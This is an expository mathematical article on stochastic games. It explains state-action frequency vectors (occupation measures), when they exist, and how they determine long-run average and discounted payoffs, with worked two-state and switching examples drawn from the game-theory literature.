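# State-action frequencies and long-run average payoffs in stochastic games

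## What is a stochastic game, and how is play in it described?

A stochastic game models strategic interaction over time, where the players' actions determine both their current payoffs and the situation, or state, they face next. For example, if two fishing fleets share a lake, a large catch brings in more money today but raises the chance that next season starts with few fish. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. If there is only one state, the model reduces to a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choices at every stage. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, treats two other special cases. With a single player, the model is a Markov decision process, the standard description of one person making decisions over time under uncertainty. If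 every player has only one action in each state, the model is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from state to state.

Much of the theory concerns patient players, who care about their average payoff over a very long horizon. That average depends on play only through how often each combination of state and actions occurs. The state-action frequency vector, also called the occupation measure, lists these long-run frequencies. To find which payoffs the players can reach, it is therefore enough to find which frequencies they can bring about.

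### The model

*Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2018) defines a finite stochastic game by a finite set of players, a finite set S of states, a finite set of actions for each player, a payoff function u, and a transition function q. An action profile a specifies one action for each player at a single stage. If the players play a in state s, player i earns the stage payoff uᵢ(s, a), and the game moves to state s′ with probability q(s′ | s, a). The vector of all players' stage payoffs is u(s, a). The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action profile.

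At stage 1 the players know the initial state s₁. They choose their actions simultaneously, see what everyone chose, collect their stage payoffs and learn the new state. Under this assumption, called perfect observation, the players at stage n share the public history (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₙ) of past states and action profiles and the current state. In many games the available actions differ from state to state, and Sorin's formulation in *Classification and Basic Tools* allows for that. In finite games one can assume without loss of generality that each player has the same number of actions in every state, because duplicates of existing actions can be added where there are too few.

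### Two small games

*Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) uses a game with two players and two states, the *two-state example*. Player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 acts in state 2, and each chooses between L and R.

| State | Who acts | Action | Payoffs to players 1 and 2 | Next state is 1 | Next state is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | L | (1, 1) | 1/10 | 9/10 |
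| 1 | Player 1 | R | (0, 3) | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| 2 | Player 2 | L | (1, 1) | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| 2 | Player 2 | R | (3, 0) | 1/10 | 9/10 |

If player 1 considers only their own payoff, L is better than R because it gives them 1 instead of 0 and probably moves play to state 2, where they never get less than 1. R raises player 2's payoff from 1 to 3, but nine times in ten it keeps play in state 1, where player 1 faces the same choice again. The roles are reversed in state 2. Hörner and his co-authors let the players see the state but not each other's actions. The payoffs and transitions are the same if the actions are visible too.

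In a game where a single player acts in each state, *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (2025) describes that player as *controlling* the state.

The *switching example*, from the lecture slides *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, is simpler and has only one player. There are two states and two actions. From either state, the first action always leads to state 1 and the second always leads to state 2. In the slides, the reward is 2 at every stage in state 1 and −2 at every stage in state 2, whatever the action.

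### Strategies

A strategy for player i assigns to every public history a probability distribution over player i's actions. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player, and the players randomise independently given the history. In the two-state example, one strategy profile is for both players to choose R until somebody chooses L, and to choose L from then on.

A correlated strategy is a rule that, after each history, draws an action profile from a joint distribution. Every strategy profile is also a correlated strategy, but the converse can fail. Suppose two players each choose between A and B, and a correlated strategy picks (A, A) or (B, B) with probability 1/2 each. No strategy profile can reproduce this, because if each player independently chooses A half the time, their actions differ half the time. In the two-state example, every correlated strategy is a strategy profile,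 because only one player acts at a time.

A strategy is stationary if it depends only on the current state. In the two-state example, "in state 1, choose L with probability 1/3" is a stationary strategy for player 1. A stationary strategy is pure if it never randomises, as with "in state 1, always choose R". A finite game has finitely many pure stationary profiles. The two-state example has four, because each player either always chooses L or always chooses R. The switching example also has four: always go to state 1, always go to state 2, always stay, and always switch.

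### Discounted and long-run average payoffs

An infinite play of the game gives each player an infinite stream of stage payoffs. To compare streams one has to turn each of them into a single number, and the literature does this in several ways. Fix an initial state and a strategy profile, and let E stand for the expected value over the random course of play. The *N-stage average* for player i is

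(1/N) · E[ Σₙ uᵢ(sₙ, aₙ) ], with the sum over n = 1, …, N.

The *discounted payoff* uses a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the weight of the next stage relative to the present one:

(1 − δ) · E[ Σₙ δⁿ⁻¹ uᵢ(sₙ, aₙ) ], with the sum over n = 1, 2, 3, ….

The factor 1 − δ makes the weights add up to one, so a player who earns 1 at every stage has a discounted payoff of 1 for any δ. The symbol λ can be confusing because Solan uses it for the discount factor, while Sorin uses it for 1 − δ.

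The *long-run average payoff* is the limit of the N-stage average as N grows. Neyman warns that this limit need not exist, since a strategy can make the averages oscillate forever without converging. The limit always exists for stationary profiles.

Players are patient when δ is near 1, and their discounted payoffs then approach the long-run average because early stages carry little weight. The first 100 stages together have weight 1 − δ¹⁰⁰, which is 63 per cent of the total when δ = 0.99, under 10 per cent when δ = 0.999, and 1 per cent when δ = 0.9999. Rearranging the discounted sum shows that the discounted payoff is a weighted average of all the N-stage averages, in which the average over the first N stages has weight (1 − δ)²Nδᴺ⁻¹. As δ approaches 1, the weight on any particular N shrinks to zero, leaving almost all the weight on very long horizons. So if the N-stage averages converge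 to some number, the discounted payoff converges to the same number.

### Stationary play as a Markov chain

Once the players follow a stationary profile x, the past stops mattering and the current state alone fixes the odds of the next one. Write x(a | s) for the probability that the players play a in state s. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then

P(s, s′) = Σₐ x(a | s) · q(s′ | s, a),

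and the states follow a Markov chain with transition matrix P.

Solan calls a set of states *closed* under x if play never leaves the set after entering it, and *irreducible* if it is closed and contains no smaller closed set. States that belong to no irreducible set are *transient*. Play may visit transient states at first, but with probability one it eventually enters an irreducible set and stays there.

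Each irreducible set has exactly one *invariant distribution*. This is a probability distribution μ over its states with

μ(s′) = Σₛ μ(s) · P(s, s′) for every state s′ in the set.

If the current state has distribution μ, so does the next one. The equation also means that play enters each state as often as it leaves. The long-run share of stages that play spends in state s is μ(s).

In the two-state example, every action leaves the current state with probability at least 1/10. Both states therefore form one irreducible set under every stationary profile, and the initial state does not affect the long-run shares. If player 1 always chooses L and player 2 always chooses R, the next state is 2 with probability 9/10 from either state, so the invariant distribution puts 1/10 on state 1 and 9/10 on state 2. If both players always choose R, or both always choose L, the invariant distribution puts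 1/2 on each state. Starting from state 1, the probability of being in state 1 at successive stages falls slowly towards 1/2 when both choose R (1, 0.9, 0.82, 0.756, ...). When both choose L, it oscillates around 1/2 with shrinking amplitude (1, 0.1, 0.82, 0.244, ...).

In the switching example, a player who starts in state 1 and always switches is in state 1 at every odd stage and in state 2 at every even stage. The probability of being in state 1 therefore alternates between 1 and 0 forever, but its running average tends to 1/2. Neyman states more generally that, for every finite transition matrix P, the averages (I + P + … + Pᴺ⁻¹)/N converge to a matrix Q, where I is the identity matrix, with an error of at most a constant divided by N. Row s of Q gives the expected long-run share of stages spent in each state when play starts in s.

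The initial state affects the long-run shares only when there is more than one irreducible set. If the player in the switching example always stays, states 1 and 2 are each irreducible, and play never leaves the initial state. If the player always goes to state 1, only state 1 is irreducible and state 2 is transient. When play starts in a transient state and there are several irreducible sets, a state's expected long-run share is the probability that play ends up in its irreducible set, multiplied by the state's weight in that set's invariant distribution. For example, if play has a 1/3 chance of ending up in a set where some state has invariant weight 1/2, that state's expected share is 1/6, although its share in any single play is either 1/2 or 0.

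The matrix Q also relates the discounted payoff to the average payoff for stationary play. Let r be the vector of a player's expected stage payoffs, with one entry for each state. The discounted payoffs from each initial state are the entries of (1 − δ)(I − δP)⁻¹r. In *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, Thuijsman uses a result of David Blackwell to show that this vector converges to Qr, the vector of long-run average payoffs, as δ tends to 1.

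Unlike irreducibility, which depends on the profile, the related notion of a communicating set depends only on the game. It describes where the players could go if they cooperated. In Solan's terms, a state s *leads* to s′ within a set C if some strategy profile takes play from s to s′ with probability one before play exits C. A set is *communicating* if each of its states leads to every other within the set. In the switching example, the two states form a communicating set, even though a player who always stays will see only one of them. An absorbing state, which play cannot leave whatever the players do, belongs to no communicating set except the one containing only that state.

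### Min-max values and the folk theorem for repeated games

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The *min-max value* of player i is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player i when player i responds optimally to their strategies. Player i's equilibrium payoff cannot be lower than this value, which may depend on the initial state and on δ. Solan notes that the min-max value converges as δ tends to 1, and the limit is the value that matters for patient players.

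In the two-state example, each player's min-max value is 1 from either initial state. Player 1 can secure 1 at every stage by always choosing L, because player 1's payoff in state 2 is either 1 or 3. Player 2 can hold player 1 to at most 1 at every stage by always choosing L in state 2. The same argument works with the players exchanged.

A payoff vector is *feasible* if some joint play attains it, and *individually rational* if it gives every player at least the min-max value. No equilibrium can give a player less than that, since the player would do better by responding optimally to the others. The folk theorem for repeated games is a converse. As *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) summarizes it, every feasible and individually rational payoff vector of the one-shot game can be the average payoff of a Nash equilibrium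 when the players repeat the game forever. Their earlier paper, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), obtains such payoffs for players who discount but are patient enough, in equilibria that remain equilibria after every history, if there are only two players or the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.

In a repeated game, the players can use any action profile at any stage, so every weighted average of the stage payoffs is feasible in the long run. In a stochastic game, they can get a stage payoff only when play is in a state that offers it. In the two-state example, the vector (3, 0) is a stage payoff but not a feasible long-run average. Play leaves state 2 with probability at least 1/10 after every stage there and returns from state 1 with probability at most 9/10, so in the long run at most nine stages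 in ten can be in state 2.

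## What is the state-action frequency vector, and when does it exist?

In the two-state example, play can be in state 2 for at most nine stages in ten in the long run. Payoffs depend on the players' actions as well as the state, so to determine long-run average payoffs we have to count how often each pair of state and action profile occurs.

### The definition

Fix an initial state s₁ and a correlated strategy. Let 1{sₙ = s, aₙ = a} equal 1 if the players play a in state s at stage n, and 0 otherwise. Solan defines the state-action frequency vector ρ by

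ρ(s, a) = lim (1/N) · E[ Σₙ 1{sₙ = s, aₙ = a} ] as N → ∞, with the sum over n = 1, …, N.

The sum counts the stages, among the first N, at which the players play a in s. So ρ(s, a) is the long-run expected share of such stages. It is also the long-run average, over stages, of the probability that the pair (s, a) occurs. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) uses this second form for a single decision maker. The vector exists only if the limit exists for every pair.

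With finitely many state-action pairs, ρ is a probability distribution whenever it exists. Exactly one pair occurs at each stage, so for every N the expected shares are non-negative and add up to 1, and the same is true of their limits. With infinitely many states, the limits may not add up to 1. *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) gives the example of a process that always moves from state k to state k + 1. It visits each state at most once, so every share tends to 0, and the limits add up to 0.

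Summing ρ(s, a) over all action profiles a gives the *state frequency* ρ(s), the long-run expected share of stages spent in s. If ρ(s) is positive, ρ(s, a)/ρ(s) is the share of those stages at which the players play a.

The vector records the frequencies of whole action profiles because each player's own frequencies may not show how the players' actions are correlated. In the earlier example of two players who choose between A and B, each player plays each action half the time, whether they choose independently with equal odds or use the correlated strategy. But independent choices give each of the four action profiles frequency 1/4, while the correlated strategy gives (A, A) and (B, B) frequency 1/2 each.

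The vector generally depends on the initial state. In the switching example, a player who always stays has frequency 1 on staying in the initial state. But ρ does not depend on what happens in the first thousand stages, or at stages 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because these stages make up a vanishing share of the whole. Many different strategies therefore have the same vector.

### Expected and realised frequencies

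The *realised frequency* of a state-action pair after N stages is the share of those stages at which the pair occurred in one particular play of the game. It is random, and the limit of its expected value as N grows defines ρ.

The expected frequency vector ρ can differ greatly from the frequencies in a single play. For example, if a fair coin decides whether play moves from the initial state to H or to T, both absorbing, the expected long-run share of each is 1/2. But in any single play, one of them has a long-run share of 1 and the other a share of 0.

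In the coin game, the realised frequencies converge, and ρ is the average of their possible limits. More generally, if the realised frequencies converge with probability one, ρ exists and equals the expected value of their limit. This follows from the dominated convergence theorem, which lets us exchange limit and expectation because the frequencies always lie between 0 and 1.

An example from Neyman shows that the converse is false. There are two states, and the next state is 1 or 2 with equal probability whatever the player does. The player has two actions, T and B. If the state at stage 2 is 2, the player chooses T at stages 2 to 5, B at stages 6 to 23, T at stages 24 to 119, and so on, switching at every stage whose number is a factorial. If the state at stage 2 is 1, the player does the opposite. From stage 2 onwards the probability of T is 1/2 at every stage, so ρ exists and gives each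 of the four state-action pairs 1/4. But by the end of a block that began at stage k!, the player has used the current action in at least k/(k + 1) of all stages so far. So in every play, the realised share of T keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1.

Players who maximise expected payoffs need only ρ, but a guarantee about the one play that happens requires the realised frequencies. These are the main subject of *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005).

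### Why the vector exists for stationary profiles

Under a stationary profile x, the states follow a Markov chain with transition matrix P. The probability of being in s at stage n is entry (s₁, s) of Pⁿ⁻¹, and the players then play a with probability x(a | s). So ρ exists if the averages

A_N = (I + P + … + Pᴺ⁻¹)/N

converge. Neyman states that they always do, and a short argument proves it.

The entries of A_N lie between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of these matrices converges. Let Q be the limit of any such subsequence. Multiplying A_N by P on either side raises every power by one, which changes A_N only by (Pᴺ − I)/N. This difference tends to 0, so QP = PQ = Q. Suppose another subsequence converges to a matrix R. By the same argument, RP = PR = R. Since QP = Q, multiplying Q on the right by any power of P leaves it unchanged, so Q·A_N = Q for every N. Taking the limit along the subsequence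 that converges to R gives QR = Q. Similarly, PR = R implies A_N·R = R, and taking the limit along the subsequence that converges to Q gives QR = R. Therefore Q = R. All convergent subsequences have the same limit, so the whole sequence converges to it.

This gives ρ(s, a) = Q(s₁, s) · x(a | s). Transient states have share 0, and inside an irreducible set D the identity QP = Q forces the shares to follow the invariant distribution μ_D. For every state s in D,

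ρ(s, a) = (probability that play ends up in D) · μ_D(s) · x(a | s).

The argument never uses the independence of the players' choices, so it also covers stationary correlated strategies.

Many papers on a single decision maker assume that the chain is *unichain*, meaning that every stationary strategy has only one irreducible set, possibly with some transient states. Colaço Carr and colleagues make this assumption, as do Luo and Pappas (2026) in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. The state-action frequency vector exists without it, as proved above. With only one irreducible set, the formula simplifies to ρ(s, a) = μ(s) · x(a | s), whatever the initial state.

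### The four vectors of the two-state example

The two-state example is unichain. Let p be the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2, and r the probability of moving back. Play must enter each state as often as it leaves, so μ(1)·p = μ(2)·r, which gives μ(1) = r/(p + r). In the profile LR, player 1 always chooses L and player 2 always chooses R. The entries of ρ are in the order (1L, 1R, 2L, 2R), where 1L means "L in state 1". With the transition probabilities of Hörner and colleagues, the four pure stationary profiles have the following vectors.

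| Profile | p | r | Share of state 1 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 9/10 | 9/10 | 1/2 | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) |
| LR | 9/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | (1/10, 0, 0, 9/10) |
| RL | 1/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 | (0, 9/10, 1/10, 0) |
| RR | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/2 | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) |

LL and RR have the same state frequencies but share no action, so state frequencies alone could not tell them apart.

Randomised profiles work the same way. Suppose player 1 chooses L with probability 1/3 and player 2 always chooses L. Then p = (1/3)(9/10) + (2/3)(1/10) = 11/30 and r = 27/30, so the share of state 1 is 27/38. Splitting this between L and R in the ratio 1 to 2 gives ρ = (9/38, 18/38, 11/38, 0).

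### Strategies with a finite memory

Many useful strategies require the players to remember something, such as whether anyone has deviated, so they are not stationary. If the memory is finite, ρ still exists. Solan models such a strategy as an *automaton*, a device with finitely many internal states. The current internal state determines the probabilities of the player's actions. After each stage the automaton moves to a new internal state, which may depend on the old one, the action profile and the new state of the game.

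Let m stand for the internal states of all the players' automata together. The future depends on the past only through the pair (s, m), so these pairs follow a Markov chain. Write f(a | s, m) for the probability that the players play a, and g(m′ | m, a, s′) for the probability that the memory changes to m′. The chain moves from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with probability

Σₐ f(a | s, m) · q(s′ | s, a) · g(m′ | m, a, s′).

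There are finitely many pairs, so the proof for stationary profiles applies to this larger chain and gives each pair a long-run share π(s, m). Then ρ(s, a) is the sum of π(s, m) · f(a | s, m) over all m. In *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) use essentially this construction, with the chosen action as a third component. They also note that realised averages converge with probability one under any finite-memory strategy.

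Small changes in a strategy can cause large changes in ρ when they alter which pairs are transient. In the earlier profile for the two-state example, both players choose R until somebody chooses L, and L from then on. The memory has two values, "no L yet" and "L has occurred", which gives four pairs. Play starts with "no L yet" and stays there, so the vector is that of RR, (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). If, as long as no L has occurred, the player whose turn it is chooses L by mistake with probability 1/1,000, the first mistake comes after 1,000 stages on average. The pairs with "no L yet" are then transient, and the vector becomes that of LL, (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0). Any positive probability of a mistake has the same effect.

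### A strategy without a frequency vector

A player with unlimited memory can prevent the averages from converging. In the switching example, suppose the player alternates between state 1 and state 2, starting in state 1, in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... stages. Nothing is random, so the expected and realised frequencies are equal. The frequencies at the end of successive blocks are as follows.

| Stages so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 |
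|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages in state 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 85 |
| Share of state 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.677 | 0.333 | 0.669 |

The share of state 1 is exactly 1/3 after every block in state 2 and slightly above 2/3 after every block in state 1, approaching 2/3 over time. Because the share keeps moving between these values, it has no limit, so ρ does not exist.

The average doesn't converge because each new block is about as long as all the earlier ones together, so it can always shift the average substantially. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the same game with blocks of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The k-th block then makes up 2/(k + 1) of the stages so far, which shrinks to 0, and the share of each state converges to 1/2. The vector can therefore exist even with long blocks, as long as each one is short compared with the time before it.

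### Limit points and lower limits

Even when the averages do not converge, they have *limit points*, the vectors that they approach along some subsequence of stages. Luo and Pappas define the occupancy measure of a strategy as the set of these limit points. In a finite game, the shares lie between 0 and 1, so this set is never empty, and ρ exists exactly when the set has one element.

With doubling blocks, the player changes state only about log₂ N times in the first N stages, so the actions that change the state have frequency 0. The limit points are the vectors that put θ on staying in state 1 and 1 − θ on staying in state 2, for every θ from 1/3 to 2/3. The values in between occur because the share of stages spent in state 1 keeps moving back and forth between about 1/3 and 2/3, and stage N changes it by at most 1/N. Each limit point is a probability distribution. Taking the upper limit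 of each coordinate separately gives 2/3 for both states, which adds up to more than 1, so these numbers cannot be the frequencies of any play.

Solan avoids this difficulty by considering only correlated strategies for which ρ exists, and Colaço Carr and colleagues make the same restriction for a single decision maker. In a finite game, this restriction excludes no frequency vectors. Altman and Shwartz credit Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg with showing that, for a single decision maker, every limit point of a strategy's frequencies is the limit of the frequencies under some strategy that uses only the current state and the stage number. The result carries over to correlated strategies because they choose a whole action profile as one decision maker would.

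The restriction is harder to defend for deviations, because a theorist can recommend a strategy profile with a well-defined vector, but a player considering a deviation may choose any strategy. A definition of equilibrium must therefore assign a value to payoffs that oscillate. The usual choice is the lower limit of the average payoff, the lowest value that it keeps returning to or approaching. If the player with doubling blocks earns 2 in state 1 and −2 in state 2, the average payoff swings between about −2/3 and 2/3, and its lower limit is −2/3. Brázdil and colleagues maximise the expected lower limit. Luo and Pappas work with costs and minimise the upper limit, which is equally cautious.

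With random play, the result can also depend on whether one takes the lower limit before or after the expected value. If T pays 1 and B pays 0 in Neyman's example with factorial blocks, the expected average payoff converges to 1/2, so its lower limit is 1/2. But the lower limit in every play is 0, so its expected value is 0. Neyman also proves that this order does not affect what a lone player can achieve. In a finite one-player game, some pure stationary strategy has an expected lower limit at least as high as the expected upper limit of any other strategy. The same holds for a player who deviates while the opponents use stationary strategies, because that player faces a one-player game. The deviating player therefore cannot gain by making the averages oscillate, even if one evaluates the deviation by its upper limit.

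### The discounted occupation measure

Discounting offers another way to define frequencies. The *discounted occupation measure* gives stage n the weight (1 − δ)δⁿ⁻¹ in place of 1/N:

ρ_δ(s, a) = (1 − δ) · Σₙ δⁿ⁻¹ · Pr(sₙ = s, aₙ = a), with the sum over n = 1, 2, 3, ….

The vector ρ_δ is a probability distribution for every strategy and every δ below 1, but its limit as δ tends to 1 may fail to exist. If ρ exists for a fixed strategy, then ρ_δ converges to it, by the weighted-average argument given earlier for payoffs. Conversely, if ρ_δ converges as δ tends to 1, then ρ exists, by a theorem of Hardy and Littlewood that applies because these probabilities are bounded.

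Discounting therefore does not produce a limiting frequency in the doubling-block example either. The discounted share of state 1 is 1 − δ + δ³ − δ⁷ + δ¹⁵ − …. As δ approaches 1, this sum stays within about 0.003 of 1/2 but keeps oscillating. The ordinary average moves between 1/3 and 2/3 because it gives full weight to the latest block and none to later periods. The discounted weights fall off gradually over several blocks, whose effects nearly cancel.

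The agreement between ρ and the limit of ρ_δ can break down if the strategy itself changes with δ. Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton (2013), in *Occupation measures arising in finite stochastic games*, give an example that fits the switching game. Let the player leave the current state with probability (1 − δ)ᶜ at each stage, for some constant c > 0. For any fixed δ the two states form one irreducible set and the player treats them alike, so ρ gives each state 1/2. The limit of ρ_δ depends on c:

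| Value of c | Limiting discounted share of the initial state |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 1/2 |
| equal to 1 | 2/3 |
| above 1 | 1 |

When c = 1, the player waits 1/(1 − δ) stages on average before moving, and the discounted weights decline on the same time scale. The initial state therefore keeps extra weight even as δ tends to 1. At δ = 0.99, the player leaves with probability 1/100 at each stage, and the discounted share of the initial state is 0.668. When c is above 1, the first move usually comes so late that it has little effect on the discounted share.

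Strategies of this kind arise naturally in stochastic games. Solan notes that a stationary equilibrium exists for every discount factor but usually changes with it. To find the payoffs from these equilibria as the players become more patient, we have to let the strategy and the discount factor change together. Computing ρ for each equilibrium and then letting δ tend to 1 can give a different answer.

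## How do the frequencies determine each player's long-run payoff?

If each player keeps the same strategy as the players become more patient, the state-action frequency vector alone determines each player's long-run average payoff. This payoff is the average of the player's stage payoffs, weighted by how often each state-action pair occurs.

### The payoff formula

Exactly one pair of state and action profile occurs at each stage. Player i's payoff at stage n is therefore

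uᵢ(sₙ, aₙ) = Σ 1{sₙ = s, aₙ = a} · uᵢ(s, a), with the sum over all pairs (s, a),

because all the terms but one are zero. Averaging over the first N stages and taking expected values gives

(1/N) · E[ Σₙ uᵢ(sₙ, aₙ) ] = Σ uᵢ(s, a) · (1/N) · E[ Σₙ 1{sₙ = s, aₙ = a} ].

On the right, the factor next to uᵢ(s, a) is the expected share of the first N stages at which the players play a in s. If the frequency vector exists, this share converges to ρ(s, a). A finite game has finitely many pairs, so the whole sum converges as well, and player i's long-run average payoff is

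gᵢ(ρ) = Σ ρ(s, a) · uᵢ(s, a), with the sum over all pairs (s, a).

Solan writes the same formula for all players at once by replacing uᵢ(s, a) with the vector u(s, a). The formula applies to every correlated strategy that has a frequency vector, no matter how the strategy depends on the history. In the switching example, where the reward is 2 in state 1 and −2 in state 2, the formula reduces to 4ρ(1) − 2. A player who always switches has ρ(1) = 1/2 and earns 0 on average.

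The formula is linear in ρ. For any two frequency vectors ρ and ρ′ and any weight β between 0 and 1,

gᵢ(βρ + (1 − β)ρ′) = βgᵢ(ρ) + (1 − β)gᵢ(ρ′).

If the players achieve a mixture of two frequency vectors, they receive the same mixture of the two payoff vectors. Therefore, if the set of achievable frequencies is convex, the set of achievable payoffs is too.

When the frequencies do not converge, the formula still applies to each of their limit points. Any subsequence of stages on which the average payoff converges has a further subsequence on which the frequencies also converge, so the formula accounts for every limit point of the average payoff. In the doubling-block example, this gives the range from −2/3 to 2/3 found earlier.

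With several players, the lower limits of the average payoffs can be attained at different limit points of the frequencies. Suppose a second player in the doubling-block example always receives the opposite of the first player's reward. Each player's average then has the lower limit −2/3. Since the two payoffs add up to zero at every stage, no frequency vector gives (−2/3, −2/3), so a vector of lower limits need not be a feasible payoff vector.

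### Payoffs in the two-state example

In the two-state example of Hörner and colleagues, the stage payoffs are (1, 1) for L in either state, (0, 3) for R in state 1, and (3, 0) for R in state 2. Weighting these payoffs by the four frequency vectors gives the following averages.

| Profile | ρ, in the order (1L, 1R, 2L, 2R) | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LL | (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |
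| LR | (1/10, 0, 0, 9/10) | 1/10 + 3 · 9/10 = 2.8 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| RL | (0, 9/10, 1/10, 0) | 1/10 = 0.1 | 3 · 9/10 + 1/10 = 2.8 |
| RR | (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) | 3 · 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 · 1/2 = 1.5 |

These four profiles form a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by always choosing L, whichever action the other always chooses: 2.8 instead of 1.5 if the other chooses R, and 1 instead of 0.1 if the other chooses L. Yet both players prefer RR, which gives each of them 1.5, to LL, which gives each of them 1. The two stage payoffs add up to 2 after L and 3 after R, so the sum of the players' long-run averages is 2 plus the frequency of R. RR gives the largest possible total, 3, while LR gives 2.9, of which player 2 gets only 0.1.

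Because payoffs are linear in the frequencies, averaging two frequency vectors averages their payoffs with the same weights. Putting weight 5/14 on the vector of LR and 9/14 on that of RR yields ρ = (1/28, 9/28, 0, 18/28). Player 1's average payoff is then 1/28 + 54/28 = 55/28, about 1.96, and player 2's is 1/28 + 27/28 = 1. Applying the weights directly to the payoffs (2.8, 0.1) and (1.5, 1.5) gives the same result. Player 2's payoff equals the min-max value, and Hörner and colleagues find that (55/28, 1) is a corner of the set of equilibrium payoffs for very patient players.

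The weights in such a mixture apply to frequency vectors and generally differ from the probabilities with which a player randomises. In the earlier profile, player 1 chooses L with probability 1/3 and player 2 always chooses L. Mixing the payoffs of LL and RL with weights 1/3 and 2/3 would give (0.4, 2.2), but the profile's frequency vector is (9/38, 18/38, 11/38, 0), so the formula gives (10/19, 37/19), or about (0.53, 1.95).

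These payoffs are a mixture of the payoffs of LL and RL, with weights 9/19 and 10/19. LL gets more than a third of the weight because L usually takes play out of state 1. Play takes 2 stages on average to return to state 1 after L, but only 10/9 after R, so each choice of L accounts for more stages than a choice of R.

### What the vector leaves out

The long-run average ignores any finite number of early payoffs and the order in which payoffs arrive. Thuijsman and Vrieze (1987), in *The Bad Match; A Total Reward Stochastic Game*, illustrate both with two games in which neither player has a real choice and player 2 pays player 1 at each stage. In the first game, the long-run average is 0 from every initial state, but player 1's total payoff is 1 from one state and −1 from another, so the initial state matters to player 1.

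Thuijsman and Vrieze's second game alternates between payoffs of 2 and −2, like the switching example when the player always switches. Both initial states give the same frequency vector and an average payoff of 0. But player 1's running total is 2, 0, 2, 0, ... if the first payoff is 2, and −2, 0, −2, 0, ... if it is −2. Thuijsman and Vrieze propose evaluating a stream of payoffs by the long-run average of its running totals, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

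This *total reward* criterion refines the average payoff, and it is informative only when the average is 0. If the average is positive, the running total grows without bound and the criterion gives +∞. If the average is negative, it gives −∞. Thuijsman and Vrieze also show that a total reward game can be rewritten as an average payoff game by including the whole history in the state and using the running total as the stage payoff. The new game has infinitely many states, and its stage payoffs can be arbitrarily large.

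The frequency vector also leaves out risk. In the switching example, the player could toss a coin at the first stage, then stay forever in state 1 after heads or state 2 after tails. This gives a frequency vector with 1/2 on staying in each state. The player can get the same vector without randomness by alternating between the states in blocks of 1, 2, 3, ... stages, because the share of stages spent on switching tends to 0. The expected average payoff is 0 in both cases. However, the realised average is 2 or −2 with equal probability under the coin toss and always 0 under the blocks, so a player who dislikes risk would prefer the blocks.

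### Discounted payoffs under a fixed strategy

For every δ below 1, the derivation of the payoff formula also works with discounted weights, so the discounted payoff is exactly

Σ ρ_δ(s, a) · uᵢ(s, a), with the sum over all pairs (s, a),

where ρ_δ is the discounted occupation measure. Since ρ_δ converges to ρ under any fixed strategy that has a frequency vector, the discounted payoff converges to gᵢ(ρ) as δ tends to 1. Mathematicians call the N-stage average of a sequence its *Cesàro mean* and the discounted average its *Abel mean*, and they would say that the two means have the same limit.

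The gap between the two payoffs at a given δ depends on how quickly the effect of the initial state fades. If both players always choose R in the two-state example and play starts in state 1, the probability of being in state 1 at stage n is 1/2 + (1/2) · 0.8ⁿ⁻¹. Discounting these probabilities gives the following payoffs.

| δ | Discounted share of state 1 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
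|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.679 | 0.964 | 2.036 |
| 0.99 | 0.524 | 1.428 | 1.572 |
| 0.999 | 0.502 | 1.493 | 1.507 |
| limit as δ → 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

LL gives both players 1 at every stage, so its discounted payoff is 1 for every δ. Starting from state 1, player 1 therefore prefers RR to LL only if δ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. A less patient player 1 puts too much weight on the early stages, when play under RR is usually still in state 1 and player 1 earns nothing.

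If the N-stage averages do not converge, discounting may smooth out part of the oscillation. Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013), in *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, recall that for a bounded stream of payoffs, the lower limit of the discounted payoff is at least that of the N-stage average, and the upper limit is at most that of the N-stage average. They give examples in which just one of these inequalities is strict. In one example, the payoff is 0 from stage k! up to stage 2k!, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and 1 at all other stages. A single decision maker with one state and two actions can produce this stream.

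At the end of a long run of zeros, about half of all stages so far have had payoff 0. The earlier runs are negligible, so the lower limit of the N-stage average is 1/2. In the discounted payoff, the same run has weight x − x², where x = δ^(k!). This weight has a maximum of 1/4, at x = 1/2. The other runs add almost nothing when k is large, so the lower limit of the discounted payoff is 3/4. The upper limit is 1 under both criteria.

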